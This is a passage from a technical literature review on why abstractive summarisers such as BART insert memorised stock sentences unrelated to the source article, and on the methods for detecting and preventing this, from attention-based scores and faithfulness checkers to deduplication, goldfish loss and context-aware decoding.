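Marfurt and Henderson used information that BART already produces while it writes a summary. Their first signal is cross-attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the source contributes to the next token. When BART copies a phrase, these weights shift along the source as it writes each token. Their method matches a summary token to a source token if the two are identical and the source token has one of the four highest weights. It then uses a vote among neighbouring tokens to determine the position of any unmatched token.

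The first score is the share of a sentence's tokens that the program could match. Marfurt and Henderson included it because they had found that BART's summaries sometimes contain sentences entirely unrelated to the article, which they attribute to how the dataset was collected. They thus independently observed the kind of text that Salkar and colleagues described. They also found that hallucinations in this dataset are common in sports stories, which is consistent with the transfer-news line.

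The second score uses entropy to detect short additions within an otherwise matched sentence. In one example, BART wrote that Everton would face Manchester United "at Old Trafford", although the article doesn't name the stadium. In such additions, entropy is typically high at the first token and low afterwards, so the program gives the whole addition the score of its first token. The score is $1/(H+1)$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits, and a low score indicates a likely hallucination.

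They compared the combined method with four others on two sets of CNN/DailyMail summaries. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are high if a method finds most of the hallucinated words without flagging many others:

| Method | Ordinary summaries (0.4% of words hallucinated) | The 150 selected sentences (14.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and entropy | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Classifier trained on artificial errors | 0.07 | 0.33 |
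| Flagging words that are absent from the article | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Checking pairs of linked words by entailment | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Asking questions about names and answering them from the article | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Guessing | 0.004 | 0.14 |

The combined method has the best score in both columns, but 0.18 is still low, and the first column is based on only 57 hallucinated words. On the ordinary summaries, the share of matched tokens did slightly better alone (0.20) than with entropy. This is encouraging for detecting stock sentences, because the matching doesn't depend on the model's confidence. But Marfurt and Henderson don't expect the method to work on systems trained on XSum, where most reference summaries contain hallucinations. The method also requires access to the model's attention weights, which companies generally don't provide for models they offer over the internet.

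Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, use two simpler signals. The first flags a token if the model gave it a probability below a threshold, which was 0.2 for the model Flan-T5. To justify this, they ran Flan-T5 over summaries in which annotators had marked the hallucinations for Maynez and colleagues. The average probability was 0.2 at the first token of a hallucination and 0.5 to 0.6 for supported tokens, with a wide spread. Other systems had written those summaries, so the figures don't measure the probability Flan-T5 gives to its own hallucinations.

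Low probability is a poor sign of memorised text, because usually only the first word or two are improbable. In the earlier example, where a formula competes with an opening about the document, the formula's eight words have a geometric mean probability of 0.70 when the document is vague. The other opening's words average only 0.65, even when the document is clear. A detector that relies on average confidence would therefore rate the formula as less suspicious.

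A detector that checks each word could still catch the formula's first word, which had a probability of 0.06. But a summariser's predictions are usually uncertain at the start of a sentence, so a threshold of 0.2 would also flag many good sentences.

The second signal in the backtracking study avoids this problem. It represents each word as a vector, measures the distance from the new word to every word in the source, and flags the new word if none is close enough. In one example, the signal led the system to drop "United" from "Scunthorpe United", because the article used only "Scunthorpe". A word such as "columnist" would probably be flagged in a story about a bombing, however confident the model was. But in a story about a footballer changing clubs, "transfer", "latest" and "news" are all close to words in the source, so most of the transfer-news line would pass.

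### The model with and without the document

A more direct test is to take the document away and see whether the sentence becomes less probable. Xu and Durrett's ablation used this comparison to study BART, and several recent detectors use it to find unsupported text. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, scores each sentence $y$ by the average change in log-probability:

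$$\text{gap}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\big[\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, D) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big]$$

If each word of a stock sentence has a probability of 0.99 both with the document $D$ and without it, the gap in log-probability per word is zero. If each word of a faithful sentence has a probability of 0.7 with the document and 0.1 without it, the gap is ln 7, or about 1.9. The detector flags sentences with a small gap, so fluency doesn't prevent it from flagging a recited sentence.

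Bouke tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries and other texts that models had written from supplied documents, and on TofuEval, which contains summaries of meetings. The scores are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a random unsupported sentence looks more suspicious than a random supported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 0.745 | 0.700 |
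| Gap and related features, with a small trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.831 | 0.788 |
| A language model asked to judge each sentence | 0.853 | 0.881 |

On RAGTruth, the average uncertainty of the words scored only 0.657. Scoring each sentence separately worked better than giving every sentence the score of its whole text (0.745 against 0.690). Sentence-level scoring matters for detecting a stray advertisement, because one odd line hardly changes the average of a long summary.

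The gap is less accurate than the two checkers but takes little computing power. With a small model, it reached an AUC of 0.717 using about 1/47 of the computing power of the language-model judge. The scoring model can differ from the one that wrote the summary, so anyone can check the output of a closed system. Bouke warns that removing the document can still change the probability of an unsupported sentence if the sentence is on the document's topic. This would probably happen in the transfer-news line at the word "transfer", which is much easier to predict after a transfer story than with no document.

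*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) replaces the document with random ones instead of removing it, and measures how much the model's next-word predictions change. A second score estimates the use of stored knowledge from the model's provisional prediction after each layer, and is high if the model settles on its final word only in late layers. A text is suspicious if this score is high and replacing the document changes the predictions little.

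Across four models, LUMINA's AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 on RAGTruth. On HalluRAG, a question-answering set that covers three of the models, it ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. Average uncertainty scored 0.45 to 0.71 on RAGTruth and 0.25 to 0.54 on HalluRAG, so it was often no better than guessing. But LUMINA averages over the whole text, which would dilute the signal from a single stray line. It's also unclear whether its second score, which measures the use of stored knowledge, suits recitation. After "all the latest transfer", a model may settle on "news" very early, and LUMINA would score this as little use of stored knowledge.

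Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, come closest to separating what a model recalls from what it reads in its input. They took names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could supply each name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. They then trained small classifiers on the model's internal state to tell the two cases apart.

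The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.95 to 0.96 at the end of the name, depending on the model (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are right, and 1 is perfect). Classifiers given only the passage's text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so most of the information came from inside the model. The study covers single names in sentences such as "The town is called ...". Nobody seems to have tried such a classifier on a stock sentence. The words of a stock sentence may fit neither class, because the model could be predicting them from the preceding words of the summary.

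*TPA: Next Token Probability Attribution for Detecting Hallucinations in RAG* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that divides each token's probability among seven sources, with separate shares for the supplied documents, the words already written and the layers thought to store knowledge, among others. It then adds up the shares by part of speech, since heavy use of stored knowledge is normal for "the" or "of" but suspicious for a name. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) reports that words such as "the" and "which" depend mostly on earlier words in the same sentence, and in the example it presents, hallucinated words did too. A memorised sentence should show this dependence on earlier words very strongly.

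Most of these methods need access to a model's internals. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by taking the signals from a small open model, and its classifiers also worked on answers by GPT-4.1-mini. But these signals reflect the small model's own memory, so they can't show that GPT-4.1-mini had memorised a particular sentence.

### Faithfulness checkers

A faithfulness checker is a separate model that judges whether the source supports the summary. Many are trained on entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. These checkers need the source to work well. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a trained checker's F1 score on summaries fell from 0.96 to 0.73 when the researchers withheld the source.

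Such a checker should catch the letters opening, because an article about the Boston bombings would not imply that Farai Sevenzo is considering anything. The transfer-news line is harder to catch because it makes no claim to check against the article. The question-answering checker in Marfurt and Henderson's comparison generates questions only about names and similar phrases. It could cover at most 46% of the hallucinated words in their selected sentences, and the transfer-news line may contain no such phrases.

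Text that asserts nothing can improve a summary's score. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries. This raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.15 for four checkers (SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck), about as much as correcting a real error did. When the phrase replaced the whole summary, scores rose by more than 0.2. In one example they chose as striking, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

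They chose the phrase because its words were common in summaries that the checkers already scored highly. An advertisement, which they didn't test, may not have the same effect. But a checker that gives a higher score for an unfinished sentence can't be relied on to penalise advertising text such as "click here".

GPT-4o-mini, when asked to rate each summary's consistency with its source, was hardly affected by the empty phrases, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge. When the source was a Wikipedia article altered to contain a false claim, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake with unaltered articles. The effect is small, but it favours memorised text that happens to be true. For example, a judge model trained on text about the BBC's letters series might be more lenient towards a summary that mentions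 it.

The question put to the judge probably matters too. A judge asked "Which part of the document does this sentence come from?" will catch an advertisement that it would miss if asked "Does the summary contain anything false?"

### The training corpus

If a model's developers have published its training data, a program can search that data for the model's output. OLMoTrace, by Liu and colleagues, does this for the OLMo models. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, because only the developers have the data.

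Lookup gives many false alarms, since faithful sentences also contain many phrases found on the web. OLMoTrace reduces them by ranking runs with rare words higher. Suppose that each word of "at the end of the day" makes up one in 50 words of the corpus, and that "Farai" and "Sevenzo" each make up one in a million. Multiplying the frequencies gives about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ for the six-word phrase and 10⁻¹² for the two-word name, so the name ranks as more distinctive. But OLMoTrace keeps a fixed number of runs for a given length of output, so it highlights something in almost any summary, including one with no memorised text.

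Barmina and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace joins overlapping runs, so it can highlight a passage that no document contains. For example, if one page has "In our series of letters from" and another has "letters from African journalists", the user sees a single long match. Their program, SimpleTrace, separately checks whether the whole output occurs in the corpus.

Lookup also misses sentences in which a few words have changed, so catching them requires soft matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* tested OLMoTrace and a rival on renamed computer code. On longer pieces, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower at ranking the true source near the top.

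A corpus match is much more informative once another method has shown that the source lacks the words. For the Sevenzo summary, a researcher could search for "In our series of letters from" and "columnist Farai Sevenzo" but leave out the words about Boston, which BART could have taken from the article.

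## How can it be prevented?

Developers can change the training data, the training process, how the model chooses each word, its finished weights or its output. Two groups of researchers have worked on such methods. One wants to stop language models from reciting training text, mainly because of privacy and copyright, and the other wants summarisers to keep to the source. Stray stock sentences are relevant to both groups' aims, but neither group designed its methods for them.

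### Cleaning the training data

Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so a first step is to remove repeated text from the pretraining corpus. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) tried two ways of doing this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. The exact method finds runs of at least 50 tokens shared by two documents and deletes the run from one of them. The approximate method compares whole documents and drops those nearly identical to another. The C4 corpus's makers had already removed some duplicates, but 7.18% of its tokens were still in repeated runs of at least 50 tokens, and one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times.

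The researchers then trained three language models with 1.5 billion parameters each and had them write 100,000 texts without a prompt:

| Pretraining corpus | Share of output in exact copies of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| C4 as published | 1.926% |
| C4 without near-identical documents | 0.189% |
| C4 without repeated 50-token runs | 0.138% |

The models that showed this tenfold reduction were trained on smaller, cleaned corpora, and they predicted ordinary text about as well as models trained on the original corpora, or better. But Lee and colleagues warn that lines crediting a source often recur across pages, so deduplication may delete the credit and leave the content.

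Some memorisation survived, and even the models trained on cleaned data completed a passage correctly more often if it had been duplicated in the original corpus. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests this is because any method fast enough for a large corpus misses some duplicates. Many near-duplicates in C4 come from templates, such as flight advertisements that differ only in their cities and dates. *Merlin* (2026) reports that Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found earlier that a near-duplicate adds about 0.8 times as much memorisation as an exact copy.

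Neither method would have removed the strings that Salkar and colleagues found. The transfer-news line has eight words and the whole Farai Sevenzo summary has 22, so both are well under 50 tokens. The approximate method would miss them too, because two columns in the letters series share an introduction but little else. A threshold of eight words would catch the transfer-news line, but it would also delete many ordinary phrases. Deleting a line only if it recurs on many pages of the same website might work better.

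*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that most developers of larger models who described their data were already deduplicating it. Current models can still recite long passages of novels, so deduplication as developers practise it is evidently not enough.

Developers can also clean the fine-tuning data, which is much smaller. *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the sentence "All pictures are copyrighted" is all or part of the reference summary for 44 articles in XSum's training and validation sets, about 0.02% of the total. BART learned the sentence and wrote it for four test articles. The researchers judged all four summaries consistent with their sources, presumably because the articles contained the same notice, but they are useless as summaries. Deleting the 44 examples would probably have prevented these summaries.

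The articles need cleaning as well as the summaries. One BBC report in XSum, about a striker joining Cheltenham Town, ends with a line directing readers to another page for "all the latest football transfers". A summariser could copy this line.

But cleaning the fine-tuning data can't remove what the model memorized in pretraining. If a stock sentence is missing from the reference summaries, no fine-tuning example specifically raises or lowers its probability. The probability may still fall as the model learns to write about the document. It could also rise, since fine-tuning on one novelist's work led models to recite other novelists' books. Limiting repeated 4-grams, as Choubey and colleagues did, has the same weakness. Training only a small set of added weights reduced, but did not eliminate, the nationality errors that Ladhak and colleagues linked to pretraining.

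### Training against recitation

Another approach is to leave the repeated text in the corpus but prevent the model from learning all of it. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, do this with a small change to the training objective, which they call the goldfish loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i G_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

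Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of a training text, and $G_i$ is 0 for about one token in $k$ and 1 for the rest. $|G|$ is the number of tokens with $G_i = 1$. The model receives every token as input but is not trained to predict those with $G_i = 0$. When it later reproduces the passage, it has to guess them, and after a wrong guess its output usually diverges from the original.

Suppose that a model gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999 and each skipped token a probability of 0.95, and that it skips every third token. These are the chances of reciting a passage perfectly:

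| Length of passage | Ordinary training | Goldfish loss |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 77.4% | 1.1% |
| 16 tokens | 98.4% | 75.3% |
| 8 tokens | 99.2% | 86.8% |

The first two rows are the researchers' example, and the third applies the same formula to a text about as long as the transfer-news line. The protection comes from many guesses in a row, so it is weak for a short sentence.

Hans and colleagues tested the goldfish loss on long texts. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 times over. With ordinary training it memorised 84 of the articles word for word, and with the goldfish loss ($k = 4$) it memorised none. In a more realistic test, they mixed 2,000 Wikipedia passages into 20 billion tokens of web text and repeated each passage 50 times. With $k$ at 3 or 4, the model reproduced the passages hardly better than a model not trained on them. Scores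 on standard benchmarks barely changed. The method does require more training, because a model that skips a quarter of the tokens has to process 26.7 billion to learn from 20 billion.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) had similar success while skipping only 2% of tokens. *Apertus* (2025) then used the method to train two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Even after training on test passages from old books 128 times, neither model could continue them any better than passages it had not seen.

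Skipping tokens can also fail on stock sentences because the text before them varies. If the model skipped different tokens each time it read a passage, it would eventually learn them all. Hans and colleagues therefore decide whether to skip a token by a fixed calculation on the 13 tokens before it, so the same passage always has the same gaps. But the transfer-news line is shorter than 13 tokens, so the calculation for every word in it includes some of the preceding article, which differs from page to page. The gaps would then fall in different places, and after a few hundred pages the model would have been trained on every word. *Apertus* used 50 preceding tokens, which makes this worse.

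The failures that *Apertus* reports fit this reasoning. Of 10,672 test passages, the models largely reproduced 22, all from works such as the Bible and the US Constitution, which recur on the web with slightly different formatting. One extra line break is enough to move the gaps. The models also had high reproduction scores on tables, recipe lists and contents pages. *Apertus* attributes this to learning a template and considers it less risky than reciting literature, but a learned template can lead a summariser to produce text that is absent from the source.

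*ParaPO* instead trains a finished model to avoid reciting. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the first 64 tokens of a million web pages and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most accurately. A larger model paraphrased each passage, and they then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase to the original. In the table, the first two columns give the share of test passages for which the model reproduced more than half of the withheld text, and all figures are percentages:

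| Model | Web pages | Books | 11-word runs in creative writing found on the web | Quotations recalled on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Trained to forget a set of books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Trained to prefer paraphrases | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Tulu 3 (Llama after instruction training) | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Tulu 3 with switchable copying, set to "no" | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
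| The same model, set to "yes" | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

Training a model to forget particular books had little effect on its recitation of anything else, so developers could remove a stock sentence this way only if they knew it in advance. Training a model to prefer paraphrases reduced recitation more broadly, but the model almost lost the ability to quote. The last two rows are from a version that learned to follow a setting in its instructions that allows or forbids copying. It still recalled quotations when copying was allowed, so the training had suppressed the memorised text without deleting it. A summariser could leave the setting at "no", since it rarely needs to recite from memory.

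However, short runs were found on the web almost as often as before. In stories by Llama 3.1, the share of 11-word runs found on the web fell from 17.3% to 14.0%, but the share of five-word runs fell only from 99.0% to 98.4%. The researchers suspect that the model learns to depart from a memorised text only after writing a good deal of it, by which point it would already have completed an eight-word line.

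Newer methods add a correction to a trained model. In Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, a detector checks each token for signs of recitation, and the correction applies only where it finds them. This suppresses memorised text about as well as strong earlier methods and uses a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power of the optimisation-based ones. The method locates recitation by comparing the model with a similar one that has had less exposure to the text. Boilerplate could be hard to detect this way, because almost any comparable model will also have been trained on it. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also reduces recitation without changing the original weights, by inserting a component that limits how much information passes through the model.

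### Changing how the model chooses words

A system can also compare the model's predictions with and without the document as it writes. Van der Poel and colleagues did this with a separate language model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, use the same model for both predictions and call the method context-aware decoding. It samples each token from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}(y_t \mid D, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

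where $D$ is the document, $x$ is the instruction to summarise and $y_{<t}$ is the summary so far. A logit is a token's score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For summaries they set $\alpha$ to 0.5. The rule then gives each token a weight equal to its probability with the document, raised to the power 1.5, divided by the square root of its probability without it. These are the candidates from the earlier football example:

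| Candidate | Probability with the document | Probability without it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In" (starts the formula) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.052 |
| "Barcelona" | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.358 |
| A rare, unsuitable word | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.032 |

"Barcelona" goes from two-thirds as probable as "In" to about seven times as probable. The unsuitable word stays last, though full subtraction ranked it first. Using one model for both predictions also helps with text from pretraining. If the model has memorised a formula at any stage of training, the formula should be probable without the document and the rule should penalise it, whereas a separate model might never have learned it.

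Like the earlier rule, this method has to stop a formula at its first words, because the rest is nearly certain with or without the document. It also takes more computing power, because the model has to make two predictions for every token.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models. The first two columns of results are scores from FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, with ordinary sampling and then with the new rule. The third is the share of correct answers on MemoTrap, which asks a model to finish a well-known proverb with the wrong word, for example to end "Better late than" with "early":

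| Model | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 77.8 → 84.1 | 47.2 → 64.9 | 32.5 → 44.5 |
| LLaMA 30B | 76.8 → 87.8 | 47.7 → 66.4 | 25.8 → 50.6 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 90.4 → 93.1 | 29.8 → 35.0 | 82.0 → 88.7 |

FLAN-T5, the only one of these three with instruction training, improved least, so current models may gain less than the older ones did. No one rated the summaries by hand. MemoTrap is the closest of these tests to the problem of stock sentences, because the model has to depart from a string it has memorised. But it is easier in one respect, since the instruction includes the replacement word, whereas an article about a footballer provides no replacement for "news" after "all the latest transfer". *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), a follow-up, aims to stop the adjustment from worsening output that was already good.

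Chae and colleagues change what the second prediction is based on. They keep van der Poel's separate model and its restriction to uncertain steps, but give both models a few words $d$ about the document's subject:

$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid D, d, y_{<t}) - \lambda \log p(y_t \mid d, y_{<t})$$

In practice, $d$ is three keywords from the article and the phrase "that is to say". In one example, an article quotes an optimistic forecast for Scottish businesses. Under the earlier rule, BART wrote that a business group had "issued a warning", a common phrase in economic news. With the keywords, the second model also gave the warning a high probability, so the rule penalised that wording and BART reported the forecast correctly.

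This should matter most at the start of a summary. By the end, the words already written show what the subject is, so the second model could predict a link line after a transfer story even without keywords. The measured gains were tiny. On XSum, BART's score on AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness, rose from 60.02 to 60.78 out of 100, compared with 60.09 for the earlier rule. Of 500 summaries checked, 232 still contained errors, and in 120 of these the keywords had not captured the article's subject properly.

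King and colleagues take a stricter approach, rejecting a token unless it passes at least one of eight checks. Some test whether the word, or something similar, appears in the parts of the article the model is attending to. Others accept a word if the model is confident in it or the word is common. If the search runs out of acceptable tokens, it goes back one step and tries another path. After too many failures, it produces no summary.

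Human raters found 42.2% of the system's XSum summaries fully consistent with the article, compared with 28.7% for ordinary BART, but rated its summaries slightly less fluent. The system also declined to summarise about a quarter of the articles. It produced 89 fully consistent summaries to BART's 81, so much of the improvement came from leaving out bad summaries. Declining may still be worthwhile when the summary would contain a stray sentence, since no summary is better than one about an unrelated columnist.

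Later tests were less favourable. In *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (Sridhar and Visser, 2022), four people rated 50 summaries for faithfulness on a five-point scale. King's method averaged 3.21 and ordinary beam search 3.37. Chae and colleagues also measured a lower AlignScore with King's method than without it. King and colleagues acknowledge that the settings need adjusting for each dataset and didn't carry over to PEGASUS, which may explain some of the disagreement.

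The confidence check is a serious weakness for stock sentences, because passing one check is enough and a model is very confident in the middle of a memorised formula. King's method still evidently removed one such sentence, "All pictures are copyrighted". This was among the BART summaries that lost the most ROUGE when the method replaced them. The reference summary was the same useless line, so any better summary was bound to score lower.

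Sridhar and Visser's own method checks summaries whether or not the model is confident. It completes each partial summary, uses an entailment model to score whether the article supports the result, and combines that score with the summariser's probability. Like other entailment checks, this should count against the letters opening. The method averaged 3.48 in the same ratings, a small advantage with only 50 summaries. It is slow because it completes and checks about ten continuations at each step for a beam of five. It also doesn't start checking until a summary has a minimum number of words.

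### Removing weights

Pruning sets many of a model's weights to zero, usually to make it smaller and faster. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2024) removed half the weights from five models and found that the pruned models hallucinated less. Automatic measures showed a significantly lower risk of hallucination in 284 of 300 comparisons.

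People also compared each original model's summaries of 100 news articles with those of its pruned version. For Llama-2 7B, they judged that the original hallucinated more in 31 cases and the pruned version in 14. For Mistral 7B, the counts were closer, at 12 and 10. But the pruned Llama left out more of the important information in 18 cases, compared with 5 for the original, and was more repetitive in 9, compared with none.

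The researchers suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge and so forces the model to rely on the document. The pruned models' summaries did share more wording with their sources, and the more they shared, the lower the measured risk. But a weakened model might also copy more because it is worse at paraphrasing. The pruning methods keep the weights that matter most on 128 samples of C4, so there is no particular reason to expect them to remove web boilerplate.

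Copying more from the source is an effective way to avoid unsupported text, but it can't be the only aim. Chae and colleagues found that a random sentence from the article scored 97.64 on AlignScore, far above any of the real summaries.

### Filtering the output

The last option is to block training text as the model produces it. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Choquette and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that stores the n-grams of the training data in a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses an exact match but occasionally reports a false one. If the next token would complete a stored n-gram, the system chooses a different token.

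It is hard to choose an n-gram length that works for stock sentences. A filter for ten-word runs would miss the transfer-news line, but one for five-word runs would block nearly everything, because *ParaPO* found that 97% to 99% of the five-word runs in models' stories also appear in a single web-based corpus. A summariser's filter would also need to exempt runs that occur in the source document, or the summariser couldn't quote an article that was in its training data.

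Blocking one word also doesn't stop the model from writing the rest of the sentence. Suppose the filter covers runs of seven words and forbids "African" after "In our series of letters from". The model may choose "African-American" instead and continue with the column's introduction. The result passes the filter because every long run now contains the changed word, but it is just as irrelevant to the document. Small differences in form have the same effect. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes passages that the model had clearly memorised but that exceeded the paper's limit of five edits because their punctuation and formatting differed.

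For summaries, removing the whole sentence makes more sense. A program could compare each sentence with a list of known stock lines, allowing for a few changed words, and delete any match that the source doesn't support. Zolkepli's list of Whisper's stock phrases shows that such a list is feasible, although it can't cover lines that nobody has noticed yet. Instructing current models to stay within the document takes even less work, and in one question-answering test it eliminated nearly all unsupported claims.

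### What the tests covered

Few of these methods have faced both memorised strings and unsupported content in summaries:

| Method | Test on memorised strings | Test on unsupported content in summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Copies of 50 tokens or more | None |
| Goldfish loss | Long passages from Wikipedia and books | None |
| Training to prefer paraphrases | Passages of 32 to 50 tokens, and 11-word runs | None |
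| Context-aware decoding | Endings of proverbs | Automatic scores |
| Domain-conditional decoding | None | Automatic scores and a manual check |
| King's constrained search | One stock line, by chance | Human ratings |
| Pruning | None | Automatic scores and human ratings |
| N-gram filter | Exact training text | None |

Methods that reduce wrong names and facts may not work on stock sentences. When a summariser chooses a name, the right one is often in the article, so making the model rely slightly more on the article can change the result. When the model is partway through a memorised sentence, the article contains no such alternative. The tests on memorised strings did involve recitation, but under different conditions. They mostly used passages much longer than a stock sentence and usually gave the model the beginning of the passage, whereas a summariser starts reciting when its input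 is an unrelated document.

Researchers could test the decoding methods directly with fairly little effort. They could take the CNN/DailyMail articles whose summaries contained the transfer-news line or the Sevenzo sentence, summarise them again with each method, and count how many of those sentences disappear and how many other stock sentences replace them.
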